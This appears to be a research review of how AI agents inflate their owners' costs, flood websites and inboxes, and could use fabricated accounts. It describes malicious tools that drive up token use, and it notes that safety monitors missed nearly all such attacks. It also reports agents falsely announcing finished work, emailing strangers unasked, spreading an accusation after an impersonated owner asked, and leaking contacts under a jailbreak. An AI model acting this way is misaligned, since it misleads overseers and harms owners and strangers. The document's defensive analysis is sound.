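An attacker can also raise the owner's costs by making the agent produce long output. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed only the text that a tool showed to the agent, so that the tool kept requiring more calls and longer inputs before it returned the result. On Mistral Large, average output rose 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query. The smallest increase for any model was about 65-fold. The agent usually still finished its task. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% normally, so an owner who looked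 only at the answers would see little wrong.

If the owner runs the model on their own hardware, the same attack exhausts the machine. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The share of graphics memory used by conversations in progress rose from under 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%. Harmless work on the same server ran at about half its normal speed.

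These tests used a simulator with prepared tool results. Dong and Lu tried a similar attack on a full OpenClaw installation, using a malicious *skill* (a package of instructions an owner can install to teach an agent a new task). The increases were much smaller. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, and the most expensive version raised the cost of a request on Sonnet from $0.19 to $1.01 without returning the right answer.

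| Study | Where it ran | Largest multiple | What the multiple compares | Most expensive session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Test software calling providers' models | 14,293 | Total input with the first call's input | $3.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agent | 658 | Output tokens with and without the attack | Not priced |
| Dong and Lu | OpenClaw | 16.4 | Input tokens with those of an ordinary request | $1.01 |

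The multiples measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. OpenClaw's is low partly because it sends instructions, tool descriptions and information about every installed skill with each call. Its ordinary requests are already large, so an attack increases the total by a smaller multiple. When the skill demanded long sequences of text, some agents limited their output by writing a short script to produce the text instead of generating it word by word. The repeated input still cost money. Dong and Lu priced all of it at the full rate, although providers usually discount recently processed text, so their dollar figures are upper limits.

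Losing a dollar on one request is a small loss, but a heartbeat can repeat the request. At OpenClaw's default of 48 heartbeats a day, a skill that cost $1.01 each time would cost about $48 a day, compared with $9 for ordinary requests. These daily totals are calculated rather than measured, because Dong and Lu switched off heartbeats and scheduled tasks during their main tests to limit their own bill.

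### Overruns without an attacker

The largest documented losses came from accidents. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public bug reports of 21 agent projects and confirmed 63 cases in which an agent had spent more than its owner intended. One person reported losing about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days because a fault in Claude Code made the agent repeatedly compress its own conversation history. The $2,150 loss is more than 600 times the cost of the most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues recorded. Their sessions had strict limits on turns and spending. Without such limits, an accident can continue until someone notices the charges.

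The most common pattern was a retry loop, in which a tool failed and the agent kept trying again because nothing counted the attempts. In other cases, one agent handed work to several others that all drew on the same budget, or a single image encoded as text filled the model's input many times over. In one project, the component meant to observe the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

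Khan's catalogue shows that such failures recur in independently written software, including products from the model providers. It can't show how common they are, because Khan looked for projects where they had come up, and it leaves out closed products and people who never filed a report. Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case where the fix came before at least one user had paid.

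### How well the defences worked

The obvious defence is a spending limit, but how well it works depends largely on when the software checks it. Many tools add up the cost after each call returns, so the call that exceeds the limit still goes through. Others limit the number of steps, which doesn't reliably limit spending because a single step can be very expensive. Khan tested five existing tools of both types on a retry loop with a budget of two cents, and all five exceeded it in all 30 runs. A program that estimated the highest possible cost of each call in advance, and refused any call that might exceed the limit, never went over budget.

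For a single agent, a simple four-line counter worked equally well. When several agents shared a budget, a carelessly written counter failed in all 30 runs because it let two of them spend the same money, while a properly written one failed in none. Checking in advance ties up money, since the default estimate sets aside four to six times what a call actually costs. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, because they produce hidden text before they answer and the provider may charge for more of it than the program allowed for. This is a serious gap, since many of the most capable models now work this way.

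The attack seems harder to detect than to limit. Zhou and colleagues asked models to monitor their own behaviour and had two models trained for safety review the whole record of each session. These checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Each step looked like a required part of the task, and the content was harmless. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped the cost, but the attack usually still succeeded and used up whatever the limit allowed.

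A limit keeps the bill from growing indefinitely, but the malicious tool may still spend the whole budget before the agent has finished the owner's work, and the owner then loses the use of the agent.

Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the waste earlier. Before their software sends a tool result back to the model, it checks how long the input is, how fast it is growing, how many tool calls the agent has made, and how much the session has cost. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness, the software stopped all of them. Replayed attacks can't be adapted to a defence, so they also designed seven attacks with knowledge of the limits. None of these cost more than 10.5 cents, against a limit of 10 cents. In 25 live attacks, the software stopped 23, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. At the middle setting, the check on growth raised a false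 alarm in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

Long tasks were more of a problem. The fixed limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, so the researchers changed it to act only when the input was also growing suspiciously. Keeping full tool results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising old ones. But when old results were deleted, the agent finished only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on them. When they were replaced with short summaries, it finished 10 with one provider and 11 with another.

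A fixed budget of 10 cents also stopped useful work, and the agent finished only 13 of 24 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues released a few more cents each time the software confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone, the agent finished 22, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The software ignored the model's own reports of progress, which is sensible given that Ash announced a completed setup while two endless scripts were running. The comparison used one model with the other three checks switched off, so it provides little evidence about the complete system.

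Few developers seem to have adopted anything like this. Of 3,830 public code repositories for connecting tools to agents, Zhang and colleagues found 71 with any visible safeguard of these four kinds, and none with all four. They argue that the checks belong in the software that runs the agent, but they looked mostly at the tools' side, so the survey probably understates the protection owners have. The milestone method also works only for tasks that have milestones. Software can check whether an agent has found a report, but watching an inbox, the kind of job people give to an agent that runs all day, has no end to check for.

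## How could an agent flood a website, and how much could a limited one do?

An agent can also harm strangers by sending too many requests to their website. The harm depends much more on the site than on the agent. A single agent on an ordinary computer could slow down or disable a small site, particularly one that does a lot of work for each visitor, but it could do very little to a site served by a large, well-defended network.

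### Two ways to overwhelm a site

A website runs on a *server*, a computer that answers requests. One way to overwhelm it is to fill its internet connection, which carries a limited amount of data per second. Once the connection is full, visitors' requests arrive late or not at all, even if the server is idle. The sender needs roughly as much capacity as the target has. A home connection that can send 20 megabits per second (Mbps) would take up a fiftieth of a 1,000 Mbps connection, a common size in data centres, so this kind of flood normally takes many machines.

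The other way is to request more work than the server can do. Some pages are finished files that the server only has to send, but it has to build others on request, for instance by searching a database. A request is about a kilobyte of text and takes almost no effort to send, but building the page might take the server a twentieth of a second. Thirty such requests a second use about a quarter of a megabit per second, which nearly any home connection can send. They also create one and a half seconds of work every second, more than a server that builds one page at a time can do. OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* quotes the administrator of a public archive that had this problem. The archive wasn't paying extra for bandwidth, but it was "very much short on compute" for the number of searches it received.

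Most sites save work with a *cache*, a store of finished pages that the site can send again without rebuilding them. A *content delivery network* is a company that keeps such copies on its own machines in many cities and serves visitors from them. Caches work well for human readers, who mostly want the same popular pages. Programs that work through a whole site also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the server has to build. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots made 35% of the page views on Wikipedia and its sister sites but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same traffic, a bot's page view accounted for about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

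### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose a personal website can build 20 pages a second and receives 8 requests a second. A simple formula gives the average time between a request and its answer:

mean response time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here that is 1/12 of a second, or 0.083 seconds. Building the page takes 0.05 seconds of this, and the rest is waiting.

| Requests a second | Spare capacity | Mean response time |
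|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 0.083 seconds |
| 15 | 5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 18 | 2 | 0.5 seconds |
| 19 | 1 | 1 second |
| 38 | None | Grows for as long as the flood lasts |

Response time depends on spare capacity, so the last few requests before the server reaches its limit cause most of the delay. Increasing the load from 8 to 15 requests a second adds about a tenth of a second, while increasing it from 18 to 19 adds half a second.

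The page-watching script described earlier, which makes ten checks a second, would raise this site's load from 8 requests a second to 18. Pages would take half a second to load, six times as long as before, though many visitors wouldn't notice. Three such scripts would raise the load to 38 requests a second, and none would need another model call once the model had written it.

At 38 requests a second, the formula no longer applies because it would give a negative time. The server finishes only 20 requests a second, so the backlog grows by 18 a second. After a minute, 1,080 requests are waiting, and a visitor who arrives then waits about 54 seconds. Once the scripts stop, the server has spare capacity for only 12 backlogged requests a second, so it needs another minute and a half to catch up. The backlog from a ten-minute flood would take 15 minutes to clear.

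The formula comes from the simplest standard model of a queue. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that building times follow a particular random distribution, and that the server handles one request at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that the queue can grow without limit, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the rates stay constant long enough for an average to settle.

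Real sites differ from this example. If every page took exactly the same time to build, the mean response time at 19 requests a second would be about half a second instead of one. Many servers also refuse requests once the queue reaches a certain length. At 38 requests a second, such a server would refuse almost half of all requests and the same share of those from real visitors, some of whom would reload the page and add to the load. The general pattern is reliable, in that a site responds well until it is nearly full and then quickly gets much worse, but a real site's figures could be several times better or worse than these.

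Automated visitors also tend to send requests in bursts. In Lupa.cz's *AI agenti zaplavují internet*, Václav Skála of the Czech hosting company vshosting describes asking the AI search service Perplexity to recommend a gift from a simple online shop. Perplexity sent the shop about 20 requests at once, whereas a person would have opened and read the pages one by one. On the example site, the last of those requests would wait a second even with no other visitors. Skála thought the number unimportant for one shop. But a single server can host a thousand sites, and if many of them receive such visits at the same time, the bots can use up the server's capacity. An agent that floods one small site may therefore slow down other sites on the same server.

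### A personal site and a large network

Cloudflare runs one of the largest content delivery networks and sees many attacks, but it also sells protection against them, so it has an interest in making them look frightening. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on its customers' network connections and equipment. Of these, 98% stayed under 1,000 Mbps, which the company considers more than enough to overwhelm a server or website, and 96% ended within ten minutes. Only 251 exceeded a million Mbps, or one terabit per second (Tbps).

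Cloudflare (2026) gave a rough sense of scale in its report on the first half of the year. The table adds the number of 100 Mbps connections, all sending at full speed, that would be needed to produce each amount.

| Traffic | Connections of 100 Mbps | What it could overwhelm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 1 | A server or website |
| 100,000 Mbps | 1,000 | Most unprotected data centres |
| 1 Tbps | 10,000 | Nothing certain, but it strains major internet infrastructure |
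| 500 Tbps | 5,000,000 | Cloudflare's whole network, going by its stated capacity |

An agent with one computer is in the first row, and many home connections can't send even that much. The largest attacks come from *botnets*, groups of machines that criminals have infected and control remotely. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that one botnet behind many attacks above 1 Tbps contained between one and four million machines. Spread over a million machines, 1 Tbps is only 1 Mbps each. The record in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, 31.4 Tbps, would take 314,000 connections of 100 Mbps, so one laptop couldn't produce it however well its script was written.

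An agent's own computer limits it less if it can spend money, because it can pay for an attack run from elsewhere. Cloudflare attributes the growing number of short, small attacks largely to illegal services that carry them out for a fee. Police forces in 21 countries acted against such services in 2026, taking down 53 web domains and targeting more than 75,000 customers. An owner can prevent an agent from hiring these services by giving it no means of payment.

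Floods that make a server do work also vary widely in size. Cloudflare stopped 14.4 trillion attack requests to websites in the third quarter, an average of about 1.8 million a second. Thirty extra requests a second, about one sixty-thousandth of that average, would swamp the example site.

Even a large network can let a flood reach a personal site's server. If the network has no copy of a page, it has to pass the request on to the site's own small server, and thirty requests a second can look like ordinary traffic. The network protects the site fully only if it can answer from its copies or recognise the requests as unwanted, so the site's owner has to configure it for both.

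A single agent's requests also usually come from one internet address, which a site's owner can block in a few minutes once somebody notices the attack. Cloudflare argues that most attacks are over before an analyst could read the alert. A script that an agent leaves running would be much weaker than those attacks but could go on for days. A company with staff on call would probably lose a few minutes of service, while a person who sells pottery through a small website could lose a week of orders if the attack came during their holiday.

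### Overload by crawlers

The best evidence of what repeated requests do to real sites comes from AI *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages in bulk to train models or answer users' questions. Most crawlers aren't agents in the sense used here, because no model chooses each request. Their operators have no reason to harm the sites.

An early example comes from Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software. Its *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) reports that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May 2024, almost 10 of them in a single day. A bug made the crawler fetch the same files hundreds of times each, including one of about 6 MB from 2021, although a basic check would have shown that they hadn't changed. Read the Docs used a content delivery network, but an outdated link led the crawler to an address where the network kept no copies. The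 bandwidth cost more than $5,000, which the crawler's operator later repaid.

If every file had been 6 MB, this would have taken fewer than five downloads a second on average. But the crawler needed a fast connection, about 900 Mbps on the worst day. An agent with 100 Mbps could receive at most about 1.1 terabytes a day, which at the same price would cost the site around $75. That is little for a company, but it could be more than an individual pays for hosting in a year. Read the Docs now welcomes agents and asks them to stay under four requests a second, or one a second for large downloads.

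Wikimedia had a similar problem on a larger scale. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reported that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, which the foundation attributed to crawlers. The foundation had built its systems to handle sudden surges of readers, such as when a famous person dies, but it warned in a post reprinted by The Signpost (2025) that the higher everyday load left less capacity for those surges.

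By the queue formula, if crawlers raise the example site's traffic from 8 requests a second to 15, its pages still arrive in a fifth of a second and nobody complains. But a news story that then brings five more requests a second from readers uses up all the remaining capacity. Without the crawlers, those readers would have waited about 0.14 seconds. A moderate, steady load from an agent could have the same effect, and the site's owner would probably blame the news story.

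A modest number of requests can slow a small site. The Stacks project, an online reference work in mathematics, apologised to its readers in May 2026 for a slow website. It had received 65,000 requests for bibliography entries before noon, an average of 1.5 a second if they began at midnight. The bibliography has about 700 entries, so the project concluded that more than 90 bots had each requested all of it, but a single faulty program going through the list 90 times would produce the same count. The same day's traffic included 36,000 requests from an OpenAI bot, although anyone can download the whole work at once.

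Matt Miller of the Pratt Institute in New York found that disguised bots were sending nearly a million requests a day to a small research database, enough to overwhelm systems of that size. That is between 11 and 12 requests a second, about enough to raise the example site's traffic from 8 requests a second to 19. One computer can easily send that many, although Miller's bots may well have run on more than one.

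Hackaday's *How Film Industry Data Website The-Numbers.com Got Mauled By Bots* (2026) describes how bots left a site with box-office figures more or less offline for a few months. The site dates from 1997 and was not designed for such traffic. A first wave of bots came around 2024 and a larger one around December 2025, and the founder's team eventually had to rebuild much of the site. Much of the traffic came from bots connected with prediction markets, where people bet on things such as film revenues, so AI companies were only partly responsible.

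Countermeasures can also lock out a site's readers. The technology news site The Decoder had repeated outages in May 2026, when crawlers overloaded its servers and its database connection kept failing. The editors suspected Perplexity's crawlers in particular. According to The Decoder's *Sorry for the outages*, the site's hosting provider then blocked visitors whose software identified itself in a certain way, which reduced the bot traffic but also kept out some readers.

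Many bots imitate people, so it is usually hard to tell how much of a site's load comes from bots. One of vshosting's customers, an online shop, switched off its bot protection in February to see whether it needed it. The load on its server rose at once from the usual five processor cores to twelve, and the shop switched the protection back on after twelve days. Unless human traffic jumped at the same time, more than half of the server's load during those days came from visitors that the protection would have stopped.

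These cases show how much load a site can bear, but in most of them the requests came from many machines or an unknown number. They don't show that one agent has ever caused such damage. However, the request rates that harmed the smallest sites were low enough that one computer could have produced them.

### The flaw in OpenAI's crawler

An agent with a slow connection could do more harm by getting faster computers to send its requests. In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT that would have allowed this. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* explains that part of ChatGPT's software accepted links and had OpenAI's servers visit them. OpenAI had set no limit on the number of links in a request, so one small request could make its servers contact the same website many times. The website's operator would see requests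 from OpenAI's servers and could not tell from them who was responsible.

The flaw received a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Flesch demonstrated it on his own machine, and CyberScoop mentions no attack on a real website. He tried several channels to reach OpenAI and Microsoft, whose servers sent the requests. He says they ignored or dismissed him until journalists began to write about the flaw. OpenAI then disabled the vulnerable feature, and Flesch confirmed that his demonstration no longer worked.

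Many agents have a tool that fetches web pages through another company's servers. If that tool turns one request into many, limiting how often the agent can use it does very little to limit the traffic a website receives. The company that runs the tool has to limit how many visits each request can cause, which OpenAI had failed to do.

### Has an agent flooded a website?

No public report appears to document an agent deliberately flooding a website, or a single agent's retry loop taking one down. Retry loops are common in Khan's catalogue of overspending, but the catalogue covers their cost to the agent's owner and leaves out the services that received the repeated requests. The lack of reports is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the owner of a small site usually can't tell whether requests from an unfamiliar address came from a person, an ordinary script or an agent.

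The closest documented case involves many agents and a large organisation. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of requests to the public interfaces that programs use to fetch its data. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents also crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public search tool for the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's incident report, adds that half of the queries from outside timed out and that six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

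Wikimedia's engineers have fairly good evidence that bots caused the timeouts. A ticket in their fault tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator (2026), apparently describes the same incident. Timeouts returned to their normal rate after the engineers restricted requests that matched the scraper's pattern. The engineers also planned to stop the service from slowing down the program that keeps its data current, which suggests that the service's own protection had contributed to the stale data.

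The evidence is weaker on whose bots they were, so the foundation's "may have" seems about right. The fall in timeouts shows that the restricted traffic was the problem, but not how much of it came from OpenAI. The published totals don't help much either, because they are undated. Half a million queries would average about six a second over one day but only one every five seconds over a month. Some database queries also take thousands of times as much work as others, so even a precise count would be a poor measure of the load.

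Some of the agents tried to use Wikimedia's tools as a relay for fetching data from other sites, and others took notes there about their tasks. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were meant to disrupt Wikimedia. In a case that looks similar, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they left their queries for FBI crime statistics in a log that anyone could read. Nolan mentions no outage. Spread over a week, 50,000 requests would average one every twelve seconds, which would put very little load on a university's server.

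Wikimedia publicly linked the traffic to OpenAI almost five months after the outage, following an investigation that looked specifically for OpenAI's agents. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, complained about how much effort this took and said AI companies should at least make their systems easy for website owners to identify. Someone running a small site alone would have little chance of tracing the requests.

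## How could an agent bury a person in messages?

An agent needs far fewer messages to overwhelm a person than requests to overload a website, because people read slowly. Suppose someone receives 40 genuine emails a day and an agent sends her another 960, one every 90 seconds. If she spends three seconds on each subject line, sorting the day's mail takes 50 minutes instead of two. Only one email in 25 is genuine, so she may well miss an important one.

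Attackers who flood an inbox often aim to hide particular emails that arrive during the attack, such as a warning about a payment the target never authorised (Payer and Wüest, 2026). Inbox flooding is older than language models. In 1996, a stockbroker received 25,000 emails, which would take almost 21 hours to sort at three seconds each.

If the messages come from the owner's account, they harm the owner too. Recipients see the owner's name and may block the account. Mail and messaging companies generally limit how much an account can send, and may suspend one that attracts many complaints. The owner then can't use the account for ordinary correspondence.

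An agent can also damage its owner's standing with only a few emails. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*, a reporter describes a pitch from Gaskell, an agent promoting a student's networking event. Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters, whom the student presumably also wanted to impress. When the reporter asked for the logs of its actions, Gaskell handed over those reporters' names and some of their emails.

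### Copies and individually written messages

An agent can flood one person with messages, send the same spam to many people, or easily write a different message to each person.

Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noted a sharp increase in emails of this kind. He thought the senders had told an AI system to find 500 writers, bloggers and video makers, write each of them a customised email about the sender's new project, and send it from the sender's own account. He found these emails worse than standard promotional ones because they feign personal interest.

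Individually written messages are also harder for some spam filters to catch. An email provider that sees the same text arrive in thousands of mailboxes can block the remaining copies after the first complaints. If every message is different, there are no copies to match. Filters also consider the sender's record, the links in a message and how recipients react to it, so varying the wording weakens only one of these checks.

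A person can also receive many individually written messages from one agent, or from many agents that each write once. One agent could pose as several invented people.

### More than 500 messages from one assistant

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, began trying out the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 and had it send him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and also messaged random contacts.

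Boyd called the software "half-baked" and said it had come out far too early. He later changed its code to reduce the risks. In The Star's fuller version of the story, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the project was for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks, and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines. That reply is weak in Boyd's case because he writes software for a living.

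Bloomberg didn't report a technical cause, what the messages said, or how quickly they arrived, so it is unclear whether the model wrote each message or a program sent the same one repeatedly.

On Boxmining, another OpenClaw user described a smaller fault. He had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord, but while he slept, it kept trying to restore the WhatsApp connection. Each time his girlfriend wrote to him, the software automatically sent her a pairing request, so she could get only one for each message she sent.

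A loop has no such limit. If an agent answers every incoming message and mistakes its own messages for new ones, each reply triggers another. At one reply every ten seconds, it would send 500 in less than an hour and a half. A loop may not be what happened to Boyd, but agents do have trouble staying silent. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it.

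Whatever the cause, the permission was much broader than the original task required. The agent needed to send a news digest only to Boyd's own address, but access to iMessage let it write to anyone he knew.

### A week of kind acts

The AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, a non-profit. It gives agents from several providers their own computers and email accounts, a shared chat and a goal. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to make them as wonderful as possible. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

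The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The agents checked carefully that each email had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but the only confirmed positive response had come from a chair-caning business in Canada. They had stopped requiring that an act be appreciated before counting it, probably because an agent can check its sent folder much more easily than it can find out how a stranger feels.

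AI Digest gives the total only as hundreds of emails. Its daily counts for Haiku, Opus and a third agent, Claude Sonnet, add up to 92 in the first two days. A language model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

One email on Christmas Day went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's published records. Opus chose to write to Pike without anyone telling it to. It found his address in the public history of Go's code, wrote six paragraphs about his career, and sent the email at 10:43 in the morning by clicking through the Gmail website. It had sent similar emails to two other well-known programmers at 10:14 and 10:28.

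Pike had received a single polite email, which takes a few seconds to delete, but he wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Adam Binksmith, one of the organisers, thought the agents had wasted very little of anyone's time, but admitted people had reacted more negatively than his team had expected. Pike objected to the AI industry's effects on the world and to a machine thanking him, and a count of messages or minutes doesn't reflect either objection.

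Two other programmers complained. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov asked Opus to explain to the other agents that spamming people is not kind.

On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and added this rule to the agents' standing instructions. The agents then began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, so the organisers banned those contributions and GitHub comments too. AI Digest reports that the agents stopped both times.

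The organisers had already seen a similar problem. In a November post that Willison quotes, they described how four Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably never reached anyone. Binksmith said his team should probably have changed the instructions then.

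Willison argued that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. At first he also thought that the organisers should have disabled the mail accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that the agents, with unrestricted use of a browser, could have opened free accounts elsewhere. Disabling the mail accounts would have prevented these emails only if the organisers had also restricted which websites the agents could use.

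### An accusation sent to every contact

The AI Village agents had a friendly goal, but an outsider can use an agent's contacts to hurt someone. In their eleventh case study, run after the main two weeks, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the agent Ash would spread an accusation. Natalie Shapira pretended to be Ash's owner and told Ash that a man called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She told it to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

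Within minutes of Ash sending the warning, several participants in the study were asking Shapira about it, and researchers complained about spam. Only a temporary suspension on Moltbook, unrelated to the experiment, stopped Ash from publishing the accusation there.

The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the accusation probably harmed nobody. Accusing a real person could have done serious damage even if each contact received only one email. The accused person might not receive the email at all, and so have no chance to reply.

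Agents in the same study refused several requests, including one to publish a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents and one to forge the sender's address on an email, even though Shapira called it a harmless exercise. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one method worked. The accusation may have succeeded because it seemed to come from the owner and looked like a warning that would protect people. That is only a guess from one trial with one agent, and the paper doesn't give the number of emails.

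### Many agents writing to one person

Many agents can also flood a person with messages even if each one sends only a few. iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, lets people create agents without programming. An agent there stops working when it runs out of tokens. Its owner can buy more, or the agent can earn them by selling services, so many agents email strangers to look for customers.

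Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, began to notice these emails on 9 September. He said he had received about 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money. *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (Mint, 2026), citing Nature, gives a later figure of more than 50 in one week.

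Agents sent these emails to journalists too. Ernie Smith, a freelancer who writes the newsletter Tedium, got more than a dozen in three days. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes one in which an agent corrected a claim on his website's error page and then offered to do his research. The usual price was about $25.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person coordinating the emails. This is plausible. On 25 September, iLands displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents, so if 50 different agents each wrote to Sebo once in a week, they would be fewer than one in 1,600. The agents may each have searched for people interested in AI and found the same few names.

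A limit on how much each agent can send would hardly have helped Sebo if each wrote to him only once. iLands could have limited the total number of emails he received from its agents, because it could see that they were writing to the same person. Tang said the company had added an unsubscribe option and was reviewing rate limits, ways for people to refuse further contact, and checks for several agents writing to one person. Unsubscribing from all iLands email stops further messages, but only after the flood has begun.

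The published counts come from recipients, journalists and the AI Village, and they cover very different situations.

| Sender | Messages | Period | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's OpenClaw agent | More than 500 | Not reported | Boyd and his wife |
| Four AI Village agents | About 300 | Two weeks | Charities and game journalists |
| Three AI Village agents | 92 | Two days | Developers, bloggers and others |
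| iLands agents | More than 50 | One week | Jeff Sebo |
| iLands agents | More than a dozen | Three days | Ernie Smith |

TechRadar's *Email is at an inflection point* reports an estimate by the hosting company Hostinger that automated systems generate 87% of email. That figure includes newsletters, receipts and other routine mail from ordinary software, so it doesn't show how much email agents write.

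### What the model adds to spam software

For decades, ordinary software has been able to send thousands of identical messages. A language model can also choose the recipients, read about them, write a message that fits each one and answer their replies. Opus chose Pike, read about him and wrote a message that fit him, though no person had named him or supplied any facts.

Writing a separate email for each person costs a little more than copying one. At the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices used earlier, reading 1,000 tokens about a person and writing a 400-token email would cost about 0.9 cents, or $4.50 for 500 people. If each email took one ordinary OpenClaw request at 19 cents, 500 would cost $95. An agent that clicks through a mail website is also slow. At Opus's pace on Christmas morning, about one email every 15 minutes, sending 500 would take more than five days of continuous work.

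A script can send copies of a message without calling the model, so a cap on model calls restricts individually written messages much more than copies. With 1,000 calls a day, an agent can write individual emails to at most 1,000 people if each email takes one call, but it can reach more if it drafts several emails in one call.

It is less clear whether personalised messages work better. None of the reports on these agents measures how often people replied, or compares personalised emails with standard ones. The results they mention are poor. Inc. Russia, also citing Nature, reports that an iLands co-founder knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher, and that owners still bought about 80% of their agents' tokens. Sebo didn't answer his emails, partly because there were so many. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*,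 describes an email in which an agent called Kudzu wrote that its owner had spent $147.17 on computing and that it had earned nothing.

These agents identified themselves as AI, and many asked for money, so their failure is weak evidence that messages with a hidden origin or a small request would also fail. Some of the agents did get attention, though not customers. Semafor's reporter replied out of curiosity, and Kudzu's email ended up in an article.

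The evidence on how well filters catch personalised messages is mostly anecdotal. Birchler (2026), in *My inbox*, quotes Paul Kafasis, who wrote that nearly everything in his inbox had been valid until AI "shattered that peace". Birchler receives many emails that mention something he has published and then promote the sender's product. Some such messages clearly get through, but people see only the ones that reach them, and an inbox would also fill up if filters caught the same share as before and senders wrote more. Hostinger says 44% of email reached its customers' inboxes in January 2026, but that figure doesn't separate personalised messages from the rest.

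Senders can make money even if almost nobody replies. At 0.9 cents an email, one sale at $25 would pay for nearly 2,800 messages.

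## What could an agent do with fabricated accounts?

The agents that wrote to Sebo identified themselves as AI. An agent could instead use fabricated accounts to make its messages seem to come from many people who independently agree. The target can stop twenty hostile comments from one account with a single block, but needs twenty blocks if each comment comes from a different account. A limit on message volume does little about this added difficulty, because the number of messages is the same in both cases.

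### How invented people harm a target

People reasonably take an accusation more seriously when several others repeat it. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a potter sells factory goods as her own work, and that a stranger is twice as likely to make this accusation if it is true as if it is false. One accusation then doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Five independent accusations double them five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78%. If one agent wrote all five, they are no more evidence than a single accusation, and the customer should put the chance at 18% or lower.

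The customer's only mistake is to treat five accounts as five independent witnesses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same point to public debate. The combined judgement of many people can be better than an expert's, but only if they judge independently. The paper adds that people may share a claim because it seems popular. If that happened to the potter, some of the later accusations would come from real customers, and removing the fabricated accounts would not remove them.

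Blocking also stops only the account, not whoever controls it. If the potter needs five seconds to block an account, blocking 100 takes her over eight minutes, and she will probably have read something from each first. An agent with more accounts can then start again. Per-account sending limits have the same weakness, since 100 accounts limited to ten messages a day each can send 1,000 a day in total.

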